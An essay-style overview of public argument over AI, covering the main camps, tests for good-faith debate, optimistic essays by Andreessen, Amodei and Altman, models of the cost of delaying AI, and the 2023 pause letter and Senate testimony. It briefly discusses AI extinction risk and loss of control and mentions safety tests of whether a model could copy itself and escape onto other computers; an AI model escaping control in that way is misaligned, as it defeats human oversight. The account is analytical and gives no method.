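# Public disagreement between AI developers and their critics, and whether it can be conducted in good faith

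## Who is arguing, about what, and what good faith requires

The public debate over artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether the technology will do more good than harm, and who should decide how companies build and release it. For decades only a small circle of researchers argued over these questions. The audience grew after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then company heads, investors, academics, campaigners and politicians have argued in manifestos, open letters, hearings and social media posts. Much of what they say is as much about their opponents as about the technology. They have accused one another of greed, hysteria and indifference to people already suffering, and some of these accusations have had some merit.

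### The four groups

Developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the people who lead them. They claim that AI can bring very large benefits, especially in medicine and science, and that they are fit to build it. They disagree about regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a federal agency license the most capable models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity and saw little reason for such rules.

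Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They most fear existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of their oldest organisations, wants governments to agree on an international "off switch" for work on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Others would settle for compulsory testing and reporting.

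Accelerationists believe that faster, lightly regulated AI development is the best route to human welfare. Their best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. Most accelerationists consider the risk of human extinction from AI negligible, and argue that even if it were significant, many AI systems competing in a market would contain it better than a central regulator could.

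Critics of present harms are most concerned with discrimination, labour, copyright, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. Many of them distrust talk of extinction because they think it diverts attention from people harmed by existing systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to do research from this standpoint. The group wants governments to hold companies to account for systems already in use, and it defends the right to refuse a harmful technology altogether.

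One person can belong to two groups. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes him a developer, but in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, as a safety advocate might. Two groups can also dislike the same rule for opposite reasons. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration then called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) objected to Biden's order because a threshold in computing power treats AI as a technical hazard to contain and leaves out its effects on work and the economy.

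### Two studies that map the groups

Oldenburg and Papyshev examined the picture of the future behind three camps' demands on government. They chose one founding text for each camp: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy that DAIR published in 2022. For each text, they asked what the future society looks like, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and whether people can still change course.

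The three texts give very different answers. MIRI puts survival first and favors global coordination. Andreessen puts growth first and favors markets, while DAIR wants the communities affected by a technology to be paid to help design it. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that each text presents AI's course as settled unless the public adopts its proposed remedy, and that this narrows the choices a government will consider.

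That conclusion is less well supported than the description before it. "Catastrophe will follow unless governments act" is a conditional forecast, and a person can make it without believing that anything is inevitable. MIRI would be unlikely to campaign for an off switch if it thought catastrophe could not be prevented. Oldenburg and Papyshev's treatment of DAIR is even odder, since they grant that its text rejects determinism but find determinism in it anyway. The sample is also thin, because one text cannot represent a whole camp and developers do not appear as a camp at all. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

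In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied a far larger body of material: 371,312 English-language newspaper articles that touch on AI and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, the earliest from 2018. They found recurring topics using software that groups words by the contexts they appear in. They then discussed these topics with people who work in AI, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023; 13 people took part in both rounds. They identified three main debates: how to build AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker, and whether to slow development down or speed it up.

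Interviewees who discussed moral questions at all tended to stress either the benefits or the risks and seldom weighed the two together. One said that when he hears a word like "catastrophic" he will "switch off completely". Interviewees also tended to leave hard trade-offs to other people. A man in a senior AI policy job described his role as telling others that they would have to choose.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings can backfire, because "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules" is easily shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Altman, who said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the most persistent advocates of slowing down, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. They also suggest that concern about one AI risk does not crowd out concern about another and may even strengthen it, contrary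 to a common complaint from critics who focus on present harms. Both suggestions are interpretations, since the method cannot establish causes. The sources are in English and mostly American, and the interviewees were volunteers whom Anthis found through LinkedIn events, so they do not represent the profession, let alone the public.

### Facts, values and trust

Neither study sorts the disputes by what it would take to settle them, and on that score they differ a good deal.

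Some disagreement is about facts, such as how capable AI systems are, how soon they will surpass human experts, and how likely they are to escape control. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that, within a hundred years, AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 14.4 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Andreessen has said zero and Yudkowsky more than 95 per cent. Evidence could in principle narrow that gap, although part of it is a difference in what the numbers mean. People who give one often don't say what period it covers, what counts as catastrophe, or whether they are assuming that somebody builds superintelligence.

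Now suppose two people agree on 5 per cent. One says that no company has the right to take such a risk with everybody's lives. The other answers that if AI were delayed by ten years, patients would die whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved. They disagree about whose losses count and how much risk is acceptable, which are questions of values that further measurement of AI systems won't settle. A critic of present harms may reject the whole calculation because it weighs speculative futures and leaves out the worker or defendant whom a faulty system is harming today.

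A third kind of disagreement is about who should be trusted to decide. MIRI would give the decision to governments acting together, Andreessen to the market, and DAIR to affected communities. Developers mostly want to keep it themselves, with varying degrees of public supervision. People who agree on how great the danger is and how much risk is tolerable can still disagree about who should decide. For example, one safety advocate may join a cautious company to keep reckless ones from taking the lead, while another may think that no private company, however cautious, should hold such power.

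These kinds of disagreement are hard to separate in practice. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, rest on incompatible values and assumptions. If one person defines AGI by the paid work a system can do and another defines it by how the system learns, they may watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Their dispute is largely about what is worth caring about in a mind, though they will think it is about a fact.

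### Four tests of good faith

Altman called for good-faith debate in April 2026, after an attack on his home, and people on other sides ask for it too. The phrase is useful only with a definition that does not favour whoever happens to invoke it. Arguing in good faith, in the sense used here, means arguing so that the other side could recognise its own position and could in principle change the speaker's mind. Four tests make this observable:

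1. Accuracy: the speaker describes the opponent's position in terms the opponent would accept.
2. Claim before motive: the speaker answers what the opponent claims before discussing why the opponent claims it.
3. Equal standard: the speaker discloses his or her own interests and meets the standard that he or she sets for others.
4. Openness to evidence: the speaker says what evidence would change his or her mind.

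The tests apply to every side, including the AI companies that warn of danger. Politeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an article to pass them all.

Most of this comes from argumentation theory. The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up ten rules for a "critical discussion", in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. The accuracy test is their rule that a critic must attack the position the other party actually advanced. Another rule forbids either party to prevent the other from putting forward or questioning a view. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst place personal attacks under this rule, including those that only cast suspicion on an opponent's motives, because the attacker is trying to remove the opponent from the discussion without answering them. A further rule requires a party to give up a position it has failed to defend.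 The test of openness to evidence follows from this rule, since a speaker who cannot say what failure would look like cannot obey it.

The equal-standard test has no close counterpart among the ten rules. It draws more on medicine and law, where people with a stake in a question have to declare it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst rightly treat a charge of hypocrisy as a fallacy when it replaces an answer. An executive who warns that AI is dangerous but keeps building it may be inconsistent and still be right about the danger. Failing the test therefore counts against the speaker's conduct but does not refute the claim.

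The rules also describe an ideal that public debate rarely approaches. A lobbyist or a senator argues to win over an audience rather than the opponent. Van Eemeren later accepted that arguers try to be both persuasive and reasonable, and held that they go wrong when they stop being reasonable in order to persuade. The test of openness also needs some adjustment, because evidence settles only disputes about facts. In a dispute about values, speakers can say which argument would persuade them or which compromise they would accept, and in a dispute about trust, they can name the safeguard or record of conduct that would satisfy them.

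### When it is fair to ask about motives

Motive attribution means answering a claim by saying why the speaker makes it instead of whether it is true. It usually involves the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. A company that sells AI chips has an interest in people believing that AI will raise productivity, but that interest doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

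Poisoning the well is worse, because it discredits a speaker in advance. The expression goes back to John Henry Newman, the English churchman, who complained in 1864 that Charles Kingsley had accused him of having no regard for truth and so made any reply look like another deceit. "Anyone who warns of extinction is selling something" has the same effect, because people who accept it will take each new warning, however well supported, as further proof of the sales pitch. Anthis and colleagues observe that the idea of AI claims as a Silicon Valley "marketing ploy" is already familiar, so anyone who wants to dismiss a claim about powerful AI can easily use it.

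A speaker's motives matter when nobody else can check the claim. Suppose a developer announces that an unreleased model has passed its internal safety tests, but publishes neither the model nor the tests. Outsiders then have only the company's word, which is less reliable because the company has a stake in releasing the model. If the company publishes the tests and lets outsiders repeat them, its stake hardly matters. The same applies to a campaign group that relies on an unnamed insider, or an academic who won't share the data behind a finding of bias.

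Even then, the person who raises the motive has to show what it would lead the speaker to say. Courts often give extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them, and a developer's warning about its own product looks like such a statement. Sceptics reply that the warning advertises the product's power, or that it prepares the way for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, for instance by asking for tests that small rivals cannot afford. The warning could equally well be against the developer's interest or in it, so deciding between the two requires other evidence, such as which rules the company has lobbied for and whom they would burden.

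Disputes about trust are a special case. If the question is whether a company should hold a certain power, its incentives are the subject, so a critic who examines them is addressing the claim.

### "Doomer", "decel" and "TESCREAL"

People who use a hostile label attribute a motive to their opponents in a single word. Two of the most common labels in the AI dispute, "doomer" and "decel", spread through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the accelerationists' online movement, whose followers used them for their opponents. The movement's name combines accelerationism with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people worried about AI. Four pseudonymous authors launched e/acc in a newsletter in May 2022, and *Forbes* later identified the physicist Guillaume Verdon as the person behind its best-known account.

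"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". "Doomer" predates the quarrel over AI, and people on internet forums about oil depletion were using it in the 2000s. Safety advocates had a related term of their own, "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, which appeared on the web forum LessWrong in 2009. "Decel" and "doomer" are both inaccurate labels. "Decel" suggests hostility to technology in general, though a person can want slower AI and faster medicine. "Doomer" covers both people who put the risk at 10 per cent and people who put it at 95 per cent, and the two groups may want quite different laws.

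In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, both critics of AI's present harms, coined the label "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements expect technology to transform humanity, or give great weight to the distant future, or both. Gebru and Torres treat them as one bundle with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and trace the ambition to build AGI to that bundle. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" serves to "evade accountability". The bundle includes both safety advocates and accelerationists. Torres considers the futures imagined by effective altruists and effective accelerationists "more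 or less identical".

People grouped under the TESCREAL label did not recognise themselves in it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, remarked that he had never met a cosmist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questioned whether the label is informative and objected to treating quite different philosophies as a single movement. The article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but readers can easily check the objection without knowing that.

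The critique contains two arguments of unequal strength. The first concerns AGI's eugenic ancestry, which cannot by itself show that AGI is a bad goal. To claim that it does would be the genetic fallacy. Gebru and Torres would have to show that the old attitudes still influence decisions inside AI companies, a factual claim that evidence could test. Their second argument is an engineering case against building systems whose uses nobody has defined, which Jaiswal (2025) covers in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. Engineers can test a bridge because they know the load and the conditions, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification, so nobody can say which tests would show that it is safe. This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics, and a safety advocate could make it too.

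## The claim that AI can make the future very good

Optimists argue that AGI is worth building because it could multiply scientific effort, and so could cure diseases, end poverty and make almost everything cheaper. Three of the best-known versions of this argument come from Marc Andreessen, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose wealth or position depends on AI's success. They differ in how certain they are, what they think has to go right, and how they treat people who disagree.

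### Andreessen: growth, technology and enemies

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) consists mostly of short declarations, many of them beginning "We believe". The argument underneath has five steps:

1. Everything good depends on economic growth.
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going.
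3. Free markets produce and spread technology better than planners can, because buyers and sellers know things that no central authority knows.
4. AI is a universal problem solver that can prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.
5. Slowing AI therefore costs lives, and letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder".

The claim that only technology can sustain growth is close to textbook economics. The claim about markets is less secure if it is read as a promise that everyone will benefit. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technologies create, and concludes that the other 98 per cent flows to society. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century. It doesn't show who received the 98 per cent, and it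 leaves out harm to third parties, such as pollution.

The charge of murder is the weakest step in Andreessen's argument. A regulator who demands clinical trials delays treatments, and some patients die waiting. Few people call the regulator a murderer, because untested drugs kill people too. Andreessen would have to show that slowing AI causes more deaths than it prevents, and he never estimates how many deaths AI itself might cause.

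He predicts the good outcome, and his only real condition is that nobody gets in the way. He denies being a utopian and says that change happens at the margin, but he also writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created.

Critics appear in his account only as obstacles. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but then describes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as names for a six-decade campaign of demoralisation. He thinks people who hold these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of bitterness and rage. This attributes motives to them, and it groups safety advocates with critics of present harms, although the two often disagree. He does share one fear with both groups, since he also lists monopolies and regulatory capture among his enemies.

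Fortune (2023) described Andreessen's manifesto as largely an attack on ideological opponents. In 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, a journalist objected that Andreessen was fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in general, and expected to be called a "decel" for saying so. Andreessen says he believes in free discourse and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on disliking answers that nobody may question. But when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied with counterarguments, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

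### Amodei: decades of biology in a few years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right", so its good outcome depends on avoiding catastrophe. He discusses that danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Both essays define powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work unaided for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed.

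Amodei asks how much good such intelligence would do before something else ran short. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from more ideas. He lists five limits:

- the speed of the physical world
- missing data
- systems too chaotic to predict
- human constraints such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics.

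His most detailed argument concerns biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks these discoveries are scarce because talent is scarce. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, and that scientists could have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that AI could speed them up at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century's progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

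More talent may not speed up research. A scientist who succeeds repeatedly may owe part of that success to money, equipment and a reputation that attracts good students. If so, a million AI biologists might have to wait for the same equipment. Amodei calls his predictions guesses and would like a group of specialists to write a better version.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* made nearly the opposite objection. Amodei seems to assume that AI will stay only a little above the best humans for five to ten years, and the commenter saw no argument for why it would stop there. Amodei answers in a footnote that he expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same shortages of time and data will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve.

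He is less sure that AI can bring benefits outside the laboratory, such as reducing inequality, and he sees no strong reason to believe that it favours democracy or peace. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, partly by scaling it up quickly. Safety advocates can reply that haste makes it less likely that everything goes right.

Amodei engages with critics more than Andreessen does. He responds both to people who expect AI to transform the world overnight and to people who expect it to change very little, and he admits that a company head who dwells on AI's benefits can sound like a propagandist. He is less generous to people who refuse the technology, comparing them with the anti-vaccine movement and worrying that those least able to make good decisions will be the ones who opt out. He rejects coercing them, but he doesn't consider that someone might have a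 good reason to refuse, such as not wanting an employer to monitor her.

### Altman: from prediction to condition

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) begins by announcing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence. Altman argues that shortages of intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on progress. AI now helps researchers build better AI, and robots may soon build more robots and data centres. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of electricity. With both intelligence and energy abundant in the 2030s, people could in theory have anything else.

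Altman mentions "good governance" as a further requirement, but only in brackets. He then sets out two larger conditions. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. They must then make superintelligence cheap and keep any person, company or country from controlling too much of it. Altman gives no probability that either condition will be met, and doesn't say what should happen if superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved alignment. He admits that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but expects that people will find new work and that a much richer world will be able to afford new policies. Some of his evidence is thin, such as reports from scientists that they are already two or three times as productive as before.

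Ten months later, Altman gave the conditions more prominence in *Our principles* (2026), published in the same month as his call for good-faith debate. He still hopes for widespread flourishing but says that it "is not guaranteed". His main worry is that a few companies could control superintelligence. He commits OpenAI to spreading power, giving users as much freedom as it reasonably can, sharing prosperity, building society's defences against new risks, and changing course as it learns. He accepts that OpenAI may at some point have to limit users' freedom for the sake of those defences.

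Altman also calls criticism of every OpenAI decision "very fair". That is a better standard than Andreessen's, though it doesn't tell critics what would change Altman's mind. His example of learning from experience is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now considers that worry misplaced, so in this case evidence made the company less cautious. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced AI development "when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They did not say who would decide when that was or on what evidence. In the same plan, they expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

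### Who gains, and how much

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute the idea that technology enriches everyone in due course. They argue that new machines have often enriched their owners long before raising wages. In early industrial Britain, productivity grew for decades while real wages hardly rose. Wages caught up after new industries had created new kinds of work and workers had gained bargaining power.

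Andreessen replies that wages follow marginal productivity, the amount one more worker adds to output, and that technology raises this amount. But a machine can raise average productivity while lowering marginal productivity. If a warehouse replaces 90 of its 100 packers with robots, output per packer rises tenfold, yet the owner may have no use for an eleventh packer.

Amodei expects people to stay employable as long as AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, but thinks the present economic system will eventually stop making sense. Altman says governments may need new economic models. Of the three, only Andreessen trusts the market to distribute the gains on its own, and he thinks a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

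The gains may also be small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. At an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, this would raise productivity by roughly 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

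Other economists have used similar methods and reached different results. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate in 2024 was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise output by 1.5 per cent by 2035.

These estimates mostly concern AI that takes over tasks people already do. Acemoglu thought AI-driven scientific breakthroughs were unlikely to matter much within ten years, whereas Amodei's forecast depends on them. Acemoglu's calculations could be accurate for the chatbots of 2024 but not for systems that run laboratories. A few more years of evidence should help settle whether such systems will arrive.

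### What a year's delay would cost

Safety advocates can accept all of Amodei's medical forecasts and still want to slow AI development, because people would not live to benefit from the cures if AI killed them first. Their disagreement with Andreessen is easier to see in numbers.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve that number, delaying AI by a year would result in about 30 million more deaths. But a year spent making AI safer could lower the chance of extinction, which would kill the 8.1 billion people now alive. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered that chance by about 0.37 percentage points (30 million divided by 8.1 billion), for example from 5 per cent to 4.63 per cent.

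Changing one input at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Cost of a one-year delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves deaths | 30 million lives | 0.37 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 0.07 |
| AI prevents 95 per cent of deaths | 57 million lives | 0.70 |
| AI has only an even chance of halving deaths | 15 million lives | 0.19 |
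| Years of life count instead of lives: 10 for each death prevented, 40 for each person alive | 300 million years | 0.09 |
| 100 billion future people count as well | 30 million lives | 0.03 |

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the size of the original risk. Andreessen puts it at zero, so for him no delay can be worthwhile. The same is true for someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent, because removing the whole risk would still fall short of the required 0.37 percentage points. Someone who starts from 5 per cent, the median that AI researchers gave, needs a year's delay to remove about 7 per cent of the risk. For someone who starts from 25 per cent, removing 1.5 per cent of the risk would be enough.

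The case for waiting a year therefore depends heavily on what people would do with the time. If safety researchers used it well, even a fairly small risk could justify waiting. But if careful companies stopped while careless ones caught up, the delay might both increase the danger and lead to the 30 million deaths. Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would improve safety, and people on both sides tend to assume an answer.

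Other inputs, such as the weight given to future generations, are value judgements. The calculation at least shows each side which number or judgement it has to defend.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a much fuller version of the claim in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to a risky operation being considered by a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without treatment.

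In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability *x*, or keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if *x* is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same sum would give a threshold of 33 per cent.

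In the model, a small chance of an enormously long life can also make up for a large chance of dying now. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In a later model, he therefore gives extra years less weight the more of them a person already has, with risk aversion set at 0.26. Applying that setting to the simplest model lowers the threshold only to about 93 per cent. A much more cautious setting of 0.9 would lower it to about 30 per cent.

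A choice between launching now and never launching is also unrealistic, so Bostrom asks how long to wait. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because a short wait is enough if it is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. He assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. In many of the cases he considers, he finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. That advice depends largely on his assumption about learning, and it requires companies to hold back a finished product while competitors catch up. Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

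He counts only people already alive. When he included future people in a 2003 paper, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. How long a delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whose lives count. Interests also differ among the living, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

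In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stressed that the paper leaves out other factors that matter to the decision. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would use the paper to promote acceleration and retreat to its narrow calculation when challenged. The writer of a reply, apparently Bostrom, said that he was examining one moral consideration at a time and would not endorse this one as the whole answer. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead* that both Bostrom and Amodei had argued for accelerationism, which he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Amodei, however, had complained in 2024 that people took him for a "doomer".

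### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done immense good and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths, but he thought superintelligent AI was an exception because it could displace humans. He proposed "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to attackers or to a central authority. His examples include vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking claims online.

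In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin considered what to do if defensive technology came too late. He suggested legal liability for harm done with AI, and an emergency mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

D/acc lets an accelerationist and a safety advocate agree on what to build next, even if they disagree about the chance of extinction. Altman's plans for broad defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks would fit it well. But defensive technology is often useful for attack too, since software that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first. The emergency mechanism also needs somebody with authority over the world's chips, which is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. Buterin still set a useful example in the exchange by granting his opponent's strongest claim before explaining where he thought it stopped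 applying.

### How executives and OpenAI talk about AI

Amodei and Altman both acknowledge risks, but doing so can be either a serious concession or a courtesy before a sales pitch. Two studies of company language are relevant to telling these apart.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that seven technology executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. They include Andreessen's manifesto and *Machines of Loving Grace*. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted this trust, counted the labels per thousand words and gave some of them double weight. For example, if six sentences in a 2,000-word text call technology the engine of progress, that is three per thousand words, which double weight turns into six points. He then subtracted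 each text's points against the doctrine from its points in favour, and separately calculated how evenly the text balanced the two.

The executives differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because Amodei tempers his hopes with counterarguments and non-technical remedies. Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Many authors acknowledged a risk mainly to introduce a technical solution. Pérez-Urbina also found that enthusiasm increased and the authors' views diverged further after the release of ChatGPT.

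This last finding is fragile because the study includes only two texts by each author. Amodei's scores differ at least partly because one text is about a safety policy and the other about benefits. A more serious problem is that executives gain points for the doctrine whether they acknowledge a critic's objection and answer it with a counterargument, change the subject, or attack the critic. Proposing a technical safety measure earns as many points as dismissing the concern out of hand. The score therefore cannot distinguish good-faith disagreement from evasion, although Pérez-Urbina sometimes does so by reading individual passages closely.

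*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines OpenAI's vocabulary in 424 web articles and 30 research publications from December 2015 to July 2025. Wilfley and colleagues grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. Words for safety appeared 24 times in the web articles of 2021 and 687 times in those of 2024, while "risk" rose from 12 to 386. "Ethics" and its variants appeared in only 16 of the 424 articles and never more than seven times in a year. One of the articles that used the word most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Research publications used it more often, in 31 of the 180 that Wilfley and colleagues checked.

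They connect this pattern with "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting real constraints. Their counts show that OpenAI used the vocabulary of safety more than the vocabulary of academic ethics, which gives some support to critics who say that talk of risk leaves out justice. But a company can discuss discrimination or consent without using the word "ethics". The yearly figures are also raw totals, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more, and 2025 covers only seven months. Some words also have technical meanings. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, probably because OpenAI was writing a lot about reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action.

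## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023, Amodei and Altman, who both later wrote essays on the benefits of AI, signed a public warning that it might wipe out humanity. Nine weeks earlier, a campaign group had asked companies to pause the training of larger models. In those weeks, senators and prime ministers began to discuss extinction, which had until then been a specialist worry. Critics responded with accusations of hype and hidden motives that have recurred in many later disputes.

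### The request for a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released two weeks earlier. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Existing products and most AI research could continue. FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm.

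Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories, and the list eventually reached 31,810 names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the text leaked before FLI was ready to publish it, and people added false names, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI then began verifying signatures.

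The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued partly from its opponents' own words. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and FLI replied that this point had come. OpenAI's staff could recognise the position as theirs, even if they disagreed about the timing. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), FLI also admitted that AGI might not arrive as soon as it expected. FLI was less clear about what would end the pause, since nobody had agreed which tests would show that a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

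Musk's involvement raised the question of a conflict of interest. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about $4.2 million. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and in March 2023 he set up a competitor, xAI, which he did not announce until July. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, objects that OpenAI had the strongest model, so a pause would give other signatories' companies time to catch up. This advantage would have been limited, because those companies could have matched GPT-4 but not trained anything stronger. Musk still fails the equal-standard test, because he asked a rival to stop without telling the public that he was starting a competing company. His conduct has no bearing on whether Bengio, who had no competing model to sell, was right about the risk.

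### Altman asks the Senate for licensing

Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). When Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. Developers would have to pass safety tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the results. He thought computing power was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he preferred to go by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

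Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. But the industry was not united. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

A licence can also keep out competitors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, warned of regulatory capture. Altman had just raised much the same danger, and he asked senators to spare start-ups, open-source developers and independent researchers. That counts against the simplest version of the charge that he wanted licensing to keep out competitors. But a licence for the most powerful models would still burden any small company that became good enough to challenge OpenAI. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that there were some benefits to having few companies at the leading edge, because regulators would have fewer to watch.

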